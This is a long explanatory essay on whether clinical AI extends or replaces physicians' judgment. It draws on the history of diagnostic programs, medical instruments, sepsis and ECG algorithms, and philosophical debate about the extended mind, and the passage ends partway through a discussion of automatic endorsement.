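# Does clinical AI extend human judgment or substitute for it?

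## Clinical judgment and the AI systems that now take part in it

Clinical judgment means deciding, under uncertainty, what is wrong with a particular patient and what to do about it. Clinicians have long used stethoscopes, laboratory tests and X-rays to gather findings, which they then interpreted themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also produce conclusions, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk of deterioration, or a proposed drug and dose. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s, but large numbers of clinicians and patients have begun to use them only in the last few years. Physicians, philosophers and regulators disagree about whether these systems help clinicians judge or replace their judgment, and about whether replacing it would be bad.

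### One patient, from first glance to treatment

*Medicine Beyond Machines* (Andrade, 2025) describes a patient with vague abdominal pain. A rushed physician may lean toward gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, and miss mesenteric ischemia, a rare and often fatal loss of blood supply to the gut. Suppose the patient is a 74-year-old woman.

The physician starts to gather information before the patient speaks, from how she walks in and sits. The physician then takes a history, asking when the pain began, whether eating makes it worse and what medicines she takes. Each answer changes the next question. Patients exaggerate, play things down or leave things out from fear or shame, as Andrade points out, so the physician has to interpret the account as well as record it. On examination, this patient's abdomen is soft, although she says the pain is severe, and her pulse is irregular.

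The physician perceives the soft abdomen and the uneven pulse. Judging begins when the physician connects them. An irregular heartbeat can produce a clot that blocks an artery to the gut, and severe pain with a soft abdomen fits such a blockage better than it fits gastritis. Perceiving and judging alternate throughout the visit, because the physician chooses what to ask and where to press based on what they already suspect.

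The result is a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings. According to Andrade, a physician who reasons too broadly orders needless tests and treatments, while one who narrows the list too early dismisses the diagnosis that matters. Anchoring, the habit of sticking with the first plausible answer, encourages early narrowing. The order of the list also depends on more than likelihood. A one-in-fifty chance of mesenteric ischemia can justify an urgent scan of the arteries, while the same chance of gastritis would justify very little.

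When a scan shows a blocked artery, the patient has a diagnosis, but much of the work remains. Management reasoning is the choice of tests, treatment and follow-up for a patient, as distinct from diagnosis. Someone has to decide whether to operate or clear the artery through a catheter, whether the patient is strong enough for either, and what to do if she refuses both. These decisions also depend on local circumstances. Andrade gives the example of a patient in a rural area with iron deficiency anemia. A colonoscopy may be the textbook step, but a clinician who knows that the patient can't pay for it, or dreads it, may start with a noninvasive test.

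The cognitive layer of care consists of interpreting findings, diagnosing and choosing treatment. It excludes sensing and physical procedures, such as taking a scan or clearing an artery.

### The systems in use in 2026

Assistive AI sends its output to a clinician, who makes the decision. Autonomous AI produces output that takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve the output before it takes effect. These terms describe how software is used, so a hospital could run the same program as either assistive or autonomous AI.

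Image readers are the most established kind of clinical AI. Developers train a neural network, a layered statistical model that learns patterns from examples, on large numbers of scans, slides or photographs that experts have labeled. Given a new image, the software marks a suspicious area or gives a probability of disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its first AI tool, an automated reader of cervical smear slides, in 1995. *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024), a position paper of the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, reports that the FDA had let 694 AI devices onto the market by October 2023, 531 of them for radiology. The cardiologist Eric Topol, a prominent advocate of medical AI, considers image interpretation the technology's most significant contribution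 to medicine so far. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) cites randomized trials in support.

Risk scores and alerts work from the patient's record. Clinicians calculated scores by hand long before machine learning. For the woman with the irregular pulse, a physician might use CHA2DS2-VASc, which adds up points for age, sex and past illness to estimate her risk of stroke. Newer programs weigh many more variables, run automatically inside the electronic record, and raise an alert when, say, the estimated chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) passes a threshold. Even simple prompts can change what physicians do. *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (Miller, 2002) cites a small 1976 experiment by Clement McDonald, in which nine physicians responded to 51% of events when a computer pointed them out and to 22% of comparable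 events when it didn't. A score can also be wrong in ways the clinician won't see. Andrade describes a widely used US algorithm that used the cost of past care to measure how ill people were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients.

The newest assistants for clinicians are built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Earlier programs needed data in a fixed format, but a physician can describe a case to an LLM in a few sentences and ask what else it might be. In Andrade's example, the answer adds mesenteric ischemia to the list of possible diagnoses, and the physician then goes back to the patient and orders the test. Other products, called ambient scribes, turn the recorded conversation of a visit into a draft note. *The augmented physician* (Bouabida, Chaves and Anane, 2026) cites a study of 263 physicians in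 which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. More than 80% of US physicians now use AI in their work, double the share in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's policy page *Augmented intelligence in medicine*. That figure covers any professional use, so it doesn't show how many consult AI about a diagnosis.

Some systems deal with patients directly. An early example was ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist. Today there are chatbots that ask about symptoms, conversational programs that help people manage chronic illness, and insulin pumps whose software adjusts the dose. Researchers have also tested AI recommendations in virtual urgent care, where patients consult remotely, on simple complaints that were mostly respiratory and urinary. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes as a limitation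 that the software offered no recommendation in 21% of those cases because its confidence was too low. Systems that deal with patients directly can already act autonomously. If the woman with abdominal pain first asks a chatbot and follows its advice to take an antacid and wait, she has received a management decision without a clinician's involvement.

### MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

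Computer scientists and physicians first tried to automate this work half a century ago. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, chose antibiotics by applying rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN and eight people at Stanford, and added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing where they came from. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty members. The test covered only ten cases, however, and the specialists often disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four specialists would have done the same, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated the prescription unacceptable. MYCIN never went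 into routine clinical use.

INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. It held profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each finding in a profile had one number for how strongly it pointed to the disease and another for how often the disease produced it. The program gave a disease points for the findings it explained, subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings it left unexplained, and then compared the leading candidates. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test on 19 hard published cases. The program did about as well as the hospital's own clinicians and worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print, and its makers judged it too unreliable for clinical use. One weakness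 was that it had almost no way to represent the order in which symptoms appear. In appendicitis, for example, pain typically starts around the navel and moves to the lower right abdomen before fever sets in.

A full consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes, Randolph Miller, one of its builders, recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010). He adds that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, so few needed a machine to take over the whole case. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) gave up the design in which a physician submits a case and waits for the verdict, which they thought had helped to keep diagnostic programs out of practice. Its replacement, Quick Medical Reference, was a set of tools that answered narrower questions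 within seconds or minutes, such as which diseases most resemble gout, or which findings would best confirm a suspicion of lupus. The clinician was to be the "pilot", so Miller concluded that researchers should evaluate the clinician and the program together, not the program alone.

### Extensionism and substitutionism

Miller and Masarie took a side in a dispute that did not yet have a settled vocabulary. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley later named the two sides substitutionism and extensionism in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, which argues that patients can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Substitutionists hold that AI will eventually make doctors obsolete by surpassing them at their key tasks, while extensionists hold that it will improve what doctors can do without replacing them.

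The extensionists Hatherley describes base their case on empathy and emotional intelligence, which AI lacks and care requires. Bouabida and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They argue that medical literature now grows faster than anyone can read it, so clinicians need machines to sort and summarize it, while judgment and accountability stay with the clinician. Neither argument shows that clinicians will keep making diagnoses. Hatherley observes that extensionists themselves often expect AI to displace physicians from key roles, and quotes Topol and the radiologist Saurabh Jha, who wrote that "humans are displaced to tasks needing a human element".

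That concession matters because Hatherley's terms are forecasts about a profession, while the question of judgment arises with each decision. A hospital could keep every physician on its staff and still let software decide most diagnoses, or it could use software heavily and leave each decision to a clinician's own reasoning. The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe suggests in *What is Clinical Medicine?*, on the Blog of the APA, that AI might change the craft of medicine and the physician-patient relationship so deeply that neither of Hatherley's terms would fit.

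The main professional bodies in the United States hold that clinical AI extends human judgment. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", to stress that the technology "enhances human intelligence rather than replaces it". When it issued its first policy on AI in 2018, a board member spoke of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician". Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop."

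The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) recommended that AI have only "a supportive role in clinical decision-making" and that physicians stay able to decide without it, in case it becomes unavailable. Its reasons were mostly about error. Daneshvar and colleagues write that flawed data lead to flawed outputs and that people, experts as readily as beginners, tend to rely too much on automated systems. They also grant that AI may outperform clinicians in some instances, so the College's position doesn't depend on physicians always being more accurate. ACP (2026), an ethics paper published that August, renewed the position but put the relationship between patient and physician first. According to the summary in Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the College argues that AI cannot be accountable to a patient or form a therapeutic bond.

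The same month, the AMA's own journal published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), which quoted both organizations and rejected their view. The paper argued that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians in the cognitive work of medicine, whether or not the physicians use AI.

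## Tools that extend the senses, and where sensing ends

The dispute over who should do the thinking in medicine assumes that people can distinguish thinking from sensing. Andrade makes this assumption explicit, arguing that large language models need different treatment from every earlier medical instrument because they act on physicians' thinking, not their senses.

### The argument for a "cognitive stethoscope"

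Andrade argues that the stethoscope, laboratory assays and imaging extended physicians' senses "without altering how they think", whereas LLMs "act directly on cognition itself" because they suggest diagnoses and treatments. According to Andrade, LLMs only predict the most probable output from past data. They do not analyze why something happens and cannot reassess their own assumptions, so physicians' own judgment will narrow if they accept such output passively.

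The claim about what LLMs cannot do is outdated. Current models work through a problem in steps, test a hypothesis and drop it when it fails. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a physician can defer just as passively to a model that reasons well.

Andrade therefore recommends several precautions. Physicians should examine the patient before consulting AI, and should have to justify or question its suggestions. Medical schools should have students solve some problems without it. Hospitals should agree in advance that human judgment overrides AI in emergencies and unfamiliar cases. Nobody recommends similar precautions for a stethoscope, such as forming an opinion before listening to the chest.

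Yet Andrade calls the ideal a "cognitive stethoscope", an instrument that helps physicians hear patterns more clearly without their mistaking it for the act of listening. The image fits badly with the premise that LLMs affect physicians' thinking and stethoscopes don't. For the patient with abdominal pain, a stethoscope gives the physician bowel sounds or silence, and the physician still has to think of mesenteric ischemia, whereas the LLM supplies the name of the disease.

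The stethoscope comparison can be read more charitably as advice that physicians should treat a disease suggested by an LLM as one more finding to look into, as the physician does in Andrade's example. That advice is sensible, but it makes the likeness depend on how the physician behaves, whereas the premises were about what kind of tool an LLM is.

### How instruments extend perception

The philosopher Paul Humphreys offered a more exact vocabulary in *Extending Ourselves* (2004). Alvarado (2021), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, sets out the three ways in which, according to Humphreys, an instrument can extend what people are able to know:

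- Extrapolation expands "the domain of our existing abilities". A microscope does this for sight, and a stethoscope does it for hearing when it makes faint heart sounds audible.
- Conversion takes something that one sense can perceive and puts it into a form that another sense can perceive. The sphygmograph, a nineteenth-century device strapped to the wrist, turned the pulse a physician could feel into a line the physician could see.
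- Augmentation gives access to features of the world that people have no natural equipment to detect. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, which nobody can see, hear or feel from outside the body. Augmentation mostly works through conversion, and here the machine turns voltages into a line on paper.

Paul Thagard's review of *Extending Ourselves* explains that Humphreys regarded instruments as detectors of properties and computers as their numerical counterparts, which extend calculation as telescopes extend observation. Humphreys doubted that computers had yet achieved augmentation, because he thought they did the same mathematics faster. Alvarado disagrees, and suggests that neural networks may reveal patterns that people could not otherwise find or even imagine. On either view, a tool can extend human abilities other than sensing, so working on cognition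 doesn't by itself make AI a different kind of thing.

Another philosopher, Don Ihde, classified tools by how people relate to them in use. In an embodiment relation, written (human–technology) → world, the person and the tool form a unit directed at the world. FutureLearn gives the example of a microscope, which people look through rather than at. A surgeon who feels the firmness of tissue through a metal probe has this relation to the probe. In a hermeneutic relation, written human → (technology–world), the person reads a representation that the technology provides. IEET's *(Post)Human-Technology Relations* gives thermometers as an example. A nurse who reads 39.5°C doesn't feel the patient's heat and has to know what the number means.

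Interpretation therefore entered medicine long before the computer, with the thermometer or perhaps even earlier, with the stethoscope. The stethoscope can be hermeneutic for a student, who hears a whoosh and tries to remember what it stands for, and embodied for a cardiologist, who simply hears a leaking valve. Ihde also described an alterity relation, in which the user encounters the technology as something other than themselves. An LLM that answers questions about a case fits that description better than either of the two relations usual for instruments.

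Some philosophers deny that instruments extend the senses. *Empiricism for cyborgs* (Toon, 2014) describes Bas van Fraassen's view that a microscope or a CT scanner makes new images to look at and does not extend sight. Van Fraassen compares the microscope's image to a rainbow, which everyone can see and photograph although there is no such object in the sky. Toon replies using the extended mind thesis, the idea that devices outside the head can be part of perceiving and thinking. He argues that if a Martian were born with a microscope inside its head, people would agree that it saw microbes, and that the position of the lens shouldn't matter. Hospitals don't need to settle this dispute, but van Fraassen's description is close to what radiologists do every day when they look at an image and infer what is in the patient.

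### What the stethoscope and the X-ray changed

Andrade's essay is inconsistent about whether earlier instruments changed medical thinking. Its premise is that they did not, but its opening paragraph describes technology as "reconfiguring the way in which we diagnose, treat, and even think", and its conclusion claims only that no earlier innovation could reshape medical thinking so profoundly. The work of Stanley Reiser, a physician and historian, supports these milder statements over the premise.

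In *Medicine and the Reign of Technology* (1978), Reiser described eighteenth-century physicians who relied so heavily on the patient's account that some diagnosed by letter. René Laennec first listened to a chest through a rolled tube of paper in 1816. Three years later he published a treatise that matched the sounds in living patients' chests with the damage found in their lungs after death. Physicians had known consumption as a pattern of coughing, fever and wasting, but it now became a disease of the lung tissue that they could locate by ear while the patient was alive. They could find it in someone who felt only slightly unwell, or find that a patient who was wasting away had something else.

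The stethoscope also gave the physician's account more weight relative to the patient's. Only the physician could hear the sounds and explain them, and Reiser argued that listening to the chest drew physicians away from listening to the patient. The X-ray, discovered in 1895, shifted authority again, because the film remained after the examination, colleagues could argue over it, and a specialist who had never met the patient could read it. In the twentieth century, mass chest X-rays found tuberculosis in people who felt well. Mammography later did something similar for ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Physicians seldom diagnosed it before screening, and it now makes up about a fifth of new breast cancer diagnoses in the United States.

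Reading the films required judgment. The radiologist Henry Garland reported in the late 1940s that experienced readers missed about 30% of the chest films that showed disease. Some of the new instruments were meant to replace people. The MIT Press Reader's *The Two-Century Quest to Quantify Our Senses* describes nineteenth-century machines that recorded blood pressure or response time as part of an effort to replace the person doing the sensing with "objective" measures. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports Humphreys's remark that many instruments had already displaced humans from perceptual tasks. The thermometer, for example, replaced the hand on the forehead, and few people regard that as a loss to medicine.

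So the premise is false as Andrade states it, but a narrower claim is true. The stethoscope changed medical thinking over decades by giving the whole profession new categories of disease, and it left each patient's diagnosis to whoever was listening. An LLM immediately offers a conclusion about an individual patient. Andrade could base the case for precautions on that difference, but it didn't begin with LLMs, since machines have been printing conclusions about individual patients for half a century.

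### Four outputs that are hard to place

A laboratory that measures a high potassium level reports a state, which is a fact about the patient's body. A verdict is a judgment about which disease the findings indicate, or what someone should do about it. If the line between sensing and judging is sharp, sensing tools should report states and leave verdicts to clinicians.

An ECG tracing shows the heart's electrical activity, but many machines also print an interpretation above it, such as "acute anterior infarction". That line is a judgment, and it can lead to an emergency procedure to open an artery. A trained reader can check it against the tracing within a minute, and blood tests and ultrasound provide further checks.

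Checking a program's reading of an ECG is worthwhile. *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer Programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreu-Lima and colleagues, 1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases in which evidence other than the ECG had established the diagnosis. The median program was right in 69.7% of cases and the median cardiologist in 76.3%, although the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists.

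An ECG machine's diagnosis depends on a tradeoff that the printout doesn't show. One sign of a heart attack is a rise in part of the tracing called the ST segment. In two of the chest leads, the standard criteria require a rise of 1.5 millimeters in women, 2 in men aged 40 and over, and 2.5 in younger men. Lower thresholds would catch more heart attacks but also send more healthy people for procedures. A cardiologist who applies the same criteria with a ruler accepts the same tradeoff, so the machine did not introduce it.

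The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammography in 1998. The software marked each spot that might be a mass or a cluster of calcium, and the radiologist then looked again. Of the four outputs, this mark seems the closest to pure sensing, because it only directs attention. It still involves a small judgment that the spot is suspicious enough to deserve a second look, and the absence of a mark can suggest that an area doesn't need one.

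A radiologist can easily check a marked spot by looking at it and can order an ultrasound or a biopsy, but nothing prompts anyone to look at an unmarked cancer. The software's threshold determines how many spots it marks, and false marks can lead to unnecessary tests. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, found that after clinics adopted the software, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the share of cancers detected did not rise significantly. The study followed clinics over time and did not randomize women, so other changes at those clinics may have contributed.

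Cardiologists measure the heart's pumping strength with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. It shows the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. Cardiologists can't read that figure from an ECG. *Screening for Cardiac Contractile Dysfunction Using an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained on pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 patients and tested on 52,870 others. The network identified 86.3% of the patients whose ejection fraction was 35% or lower, and correctly classified 85.7% of the rest as above that threshold.

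This output reports the state of the heart but names no treatment, and a weak heartbeat can have many causes. It is also a good example of augmentation, which Humphreys doubted computers could provide, because it finds something in the tracing that no human reader could. For the same reason, a cardiologist can't check the output by looking at the tracing. Humphreys called this epistemic opacity. Thagard explains that a computation is opaque when it runs too fast for people to follow, or when no explicit procedure links its inputs to its outputs.

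An opaque tool can still be useful. Schliesser (2026, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*) notes, in discussing Humphreys, that physicists relied on simulations that were inscrutable in practice. A cardiologist can likewise order an echocardiogram to test a tool's result even though its reasoning stays hidden.

However, some of the model's apparent errors may have been early detections. Among patients whose echocardiogram showed adequate pumping, those the model had flagged were about four times as likely to develop weak heart function later as those it had not. Cardiologists then have to decide whether a person with a normal scan and an abnormal AI reading is ill, at risk or well. Mass X-rays raised a similar question about tuberculosis.

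Two thresholds shape the result. The 35% cut-off comes from guidelines on who should receive an implanted defibrillator, so what looks like a measurement already reflects a treatment decision. The developers also had to choose how high the model's score must be before it flags someone. Suppose that 5 in every 100 people tested have a weak heart. At the reported accuracy, the model would flag about 4 of them and roughly 14 of the other 95, so about three in four people flagged would go on to have a normal scan. That is reasonable if scans are cheap and plentiful, but not where patients wait months for them.

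A potassium level exists whether or not anyone defines it. Sepsis is less straightforward because no single test detects it. Hospitals and researchers instead identify cases with rules that combine laboratory values, vital signs and treatments. A score that predicts sepsis therefore predicts whether a patient will be judged to meet one of these rules, even though it appears on the screen as a number, much like a temperature.

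The threshold matters more here than in the other cases. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, studied a score built into Epic's records software across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold they tested, the score raised an alert in 18% of stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis, and the score missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but interrupted staff even more often. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms a ward should accept for each patient found, and most clinicians who receive the alerts had no part in that choice.

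Checking is also hard because it takes time. Blood cultures take a day or more to grow, and delay in treating severe sepsis can kill. The clinician can examine the patient and order faster tests, but often has to act before getting a firm answer.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the Epic score's accuracy fell to around the level of chance when only predictions made before clinicians had ordered a blood culture were counted. Ordering a culture is a sign that someone already suspects infection. To some extent, then, the score had been detecting clinicians' suspicions from the record and returning them as a risk estimate, rather than extending their senses.

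Some alerts also tell the clinician what to do. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, based their mock-ups on one such tool. Its algorithm identifies infected patients who may be more likely to survive with one type of intravenous fluid than with ordinary saline, and the alert prompts the clinician to change the order. The clinician sees a prediction about the patient (that they belong to this group) and a treatment decision (to change the fluid) in the same box on the screen.

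In a survey of 57 emergency and intensive care staff at one US health system, 75% said they would trust AI for stable patients and 44% for critically ill ones. Their caution fits the problem with sepsis scores, because staff have the least time to check when patients are sickest. The cases were hypothetical, though, and staff may behave differently when a real alert appears.

### A graded line that often separates the wrong things

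The amount of inference rises across the four cases, and no step between them marks where measuring stops and judging starts. Even simple instruments contain some of the reasoning that people might like to reserve for clinicians. The philosopher Davis Baird, in a phrase Alvarado borrows, called measuring instruments "encapsulated knowledge" because their makers build theory into them. A thermometer has physics built into it, an ECG program has a committee's criteria for a heart attack, and a neural network has whatever it learned from 44,959 pairs of tests. Still, a thermometer leaves nearly everything to the nurse, while an LLM that recommends surgery leaves the clinician little to do except decide whether to agree.

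A graded line from sensing to judgment is not good enough, because it doesn't put the tools that need the most precautions at one end. The printed ECG interpretation is a verdict, but a competent reader can check it at a glance. The heart-function model only describes the heart's state, yet any reader would need another machine to check it.

Psychiatry is a more troubling case. "Computer perception" tools infer how a patient is doing from phone and wearable data, such as voice, movement and location. The name suggests sensing, but no scan can confirm that a teenager is anxious. The best available evidence is often what the teenager says, and the software's estimate may displace it, much as Laennec's stethoscope displaced patients' own accounts.

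*Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (Rai, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 80 adolescents, caregivers, clinicians and developers about when they would trust such tools. Twelve made it a condition that the tools support clinicians' judgment and not replace it. Seventeen looked for agreement with their own beliefs and experience, and 22 for agreement with other sources they trusted. Rai and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias. Clinicians learn nothing from a tool if they believe it only when it agrees with their hunches.

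Andrade's precautions therefore address a real danger, but they are based on the wrong feature, whether a tool serves the senses or the intellect. A hospital learns more from asking whether the clinician can get the answer another way in time to use it, and whether anyone on the ward knows the tradeoff made in setting the threshold. US device law also gives special treatment to software that analyzes medical images and signals, though for different reasons.

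Even these questions have no fixed answer for a given product, because the same output can be used in different ways. Newer mammography software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. A radiologist can glance at the score and then read the images as usual. In MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2023, examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and nearly all the others went to one. The score was used to decide how many radiologists would read each examination before any of them had seen the images.

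## When a tool extends judgment and when it replaces it

A tool extends a clinician's judgment if it gives the clinician more or better information to reason with, but the clinician's own reasoning still determines the decision. It replaces that judgment if its output determines the decision, whether or not a clinician signs the order. The same output can be used in either way, so the distinction depends on how each decision was made.

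Much writing on medical AI uses "extension" more loosely. Bouabida and colleagues describe AI as an extension of human cognition, but they give no way to tell whether a clinician using AI is still making the judgment. Philosophers of mind have debated a related but stricter claim, the extended mind thesis, since the 1990s, and Toon applied it to microscopes.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, use the example of Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so they use it to think as well as to move the shape. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does.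 They consider the implant's work clearly part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work outside the skull, and they see no reason why its location should matter.

Clark later called the general rule the parity principle. If some part of the world does what people would readily count as thinking "were it done in the head", it is part of the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers' best-known example extends their argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes to the museum too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address.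 If a double of Otto, identical from the skin inward, had a notebook that gave the address as 51st Street, he would go there instead. Only the notebooks differ, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that part of the belief is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he looks. They answer that one could equally describe Inga as believing only that the address is in her memory, but nobody does because the extra step explains nothing.

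Not everything a person consults becomes part of the mind. Four features make the notebook a clear case:

- **Constant availability.** Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can find what he needs without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he reads there as soon as he reads it.
- **Past endorsement.** The entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time.

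Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement was necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without consciously accepting them. They also thought the conditions came in degrees. A guidebook consulted once would fall short, and so would the internet for most people in 1998. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark explains that automatic endorsement requires the person to trust the information about as much as a clear memory and not usually scrutinize it the way they would another person's opinion. He excludes Google on a phone because it fails this condition.

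### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A nerve makes a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. Similarly, an LLM could constantly change what a physician thinks without being part of the physician's thinking, just as a colleague could.

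Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process thinking. They propose that thinking requires representations whose meaning doesn't depend on social convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" mean something only because people have agreed on how to use them, but Adams and Aizawa believe Inga's thoughts need no such agreement. They add that processes in the brain follow regularities that a notebook doesn't, such as human memory's tendency to favor the first and last items on a list. They concede that psychology has no established theory of what counts as cognitive.

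In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark blamed much of the dispute on failures of communication. The objectors' blog quotes his fuller reply in *Trust & Glue Versus Coupling "in the right way" 2* (2010). Clark wrote that what matters is whether the coupling makes information available for use in solving a problem, and that nobody had claimed just any coupling would do. He and Robert Wilson illustrated this with the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on. A hippocampus in a distant vat would be part of someone's thinking if it were fully integrated with the brain, while one inside the skull would not be if it exchanged no information with the rest of the brain.

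This reply answers the joke about the pencil, but "integration" is still undefined, so it's hard to say how much of it an LLM and a physician would need. Adams and Aizawa's position has a different weakness because some of their evidence is out of date. They supported the contrast between brains and devices by noting that personal computers and cell phones could not process language, or recognize faces in varied conditions, as brains do. Computers and phones can now do both. Adams and Aizawa could still say that machines do so by different means, but they would then have to explain why the means matter so much.

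Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher make a proposal more relevant to medicine in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they hold that thinking spreads across a person and a tool only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. A physician who signs a diagnosis they couldn't explain has formally taken responsibility, but it's doubtful that this meets the condition.

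### AI extenders

Unlike a notebook, which stores what someone has put into it, an AI system does cognitive work of its own. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* (2019) applies the idea of the extended mind to such systems. It defines a cognitive extender as something outside the person, physical or virtual, that is coupled to the person and makes some thinking possible or better, and whose benefit disappears when it is taken away. Losing the extender may even leave the person worse off than before they had it, because their unaided skill has weakened. Hernández-Orallo and Vold worry about the safety of this unaided person.

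They use a simple notation for the other relationships between a person A and a tool E:

| Relationship | Notation | A physician's version |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A[E] | The physician works through the case with the LLM and would do worse without it |
| Collaboration | A + E | The physician and an independent system each contribute to a joint result |
| Replacement | A ← E | The system makes the diagnosis in the physician's place |
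| Internalization | A with E absorbed | The physician learns from the LLM to suspect a blocked artery and no longer needs the prompt |

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation as an example. Someone who sends a whole novel to a translation program and takes what comes back has outsourced the job. Someone who knows a little of both languages may give the program the easy sentences, keep the ones it tends to get wrong and fix what makes no sense. The resulting translation can be better than either the person or the program could produce alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call this extension because the person controls the tool and fits its work into their own.

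Whether a tool extends judgment or replaces it depends mostly on control, which the formal definition leaves out. A physician who pastes every case into an LLM and orders whatever it recommends fits the wording of the definition, because the two are in constant contact, the results may be excellent, and those results would collapse if the LLM went offline. Yet the physician has handed over the decision. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that companies could use "extended" humans to get around bans on autonomous systems, and that regulators who watch only for autonomy might miss people who serve as little more than a front.

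An outside observer can find it hard to tell whether a tool extends judgment or replaces it. *Artificial intelligence and human enhancement* raises the possibility that AI lets people behave as if they had greater natural intelligence without increasing it. A hospital that looked only at clinical orders might mistake an average diagnostician using a good LLM for a brilliant diagnostician.

It also matters whether a tool fills a gap or replaces an ability the person already has. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* contrasts Otto's notebook, which fills a gap, with satellite navigation, which replaces an ability for people who used to know their way around a city. It suggests that people trust replacements more because they adopted them for being better. A physician who had never heard of mesenteric ischemia gains something when an LLM mentions it. But one who has stopped drawing up differential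 diagnoses unaided may trust the LLM's list more while becoming less able to see what is missing from it.

### Automatic endorsement of a diagnosis

Suppose a physician keeps an LLM open on a phone and consults it about nearly every patient. The LLM is almost always available. Networks fail, but Clark and Chalmers allow for interruptions, since Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. The LLM is also easy to access, because the physician only has to type a few sentences.

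Past endorsement is harder to satisfy. When the LLM suggests that a patient has mesenteric ischemia, the physician can't have accepted this earlier, because the idea is new to them. The LLM would meet the condition only when it retrieved something the physician had already accepted, such as their own notes on how to dose a drug.

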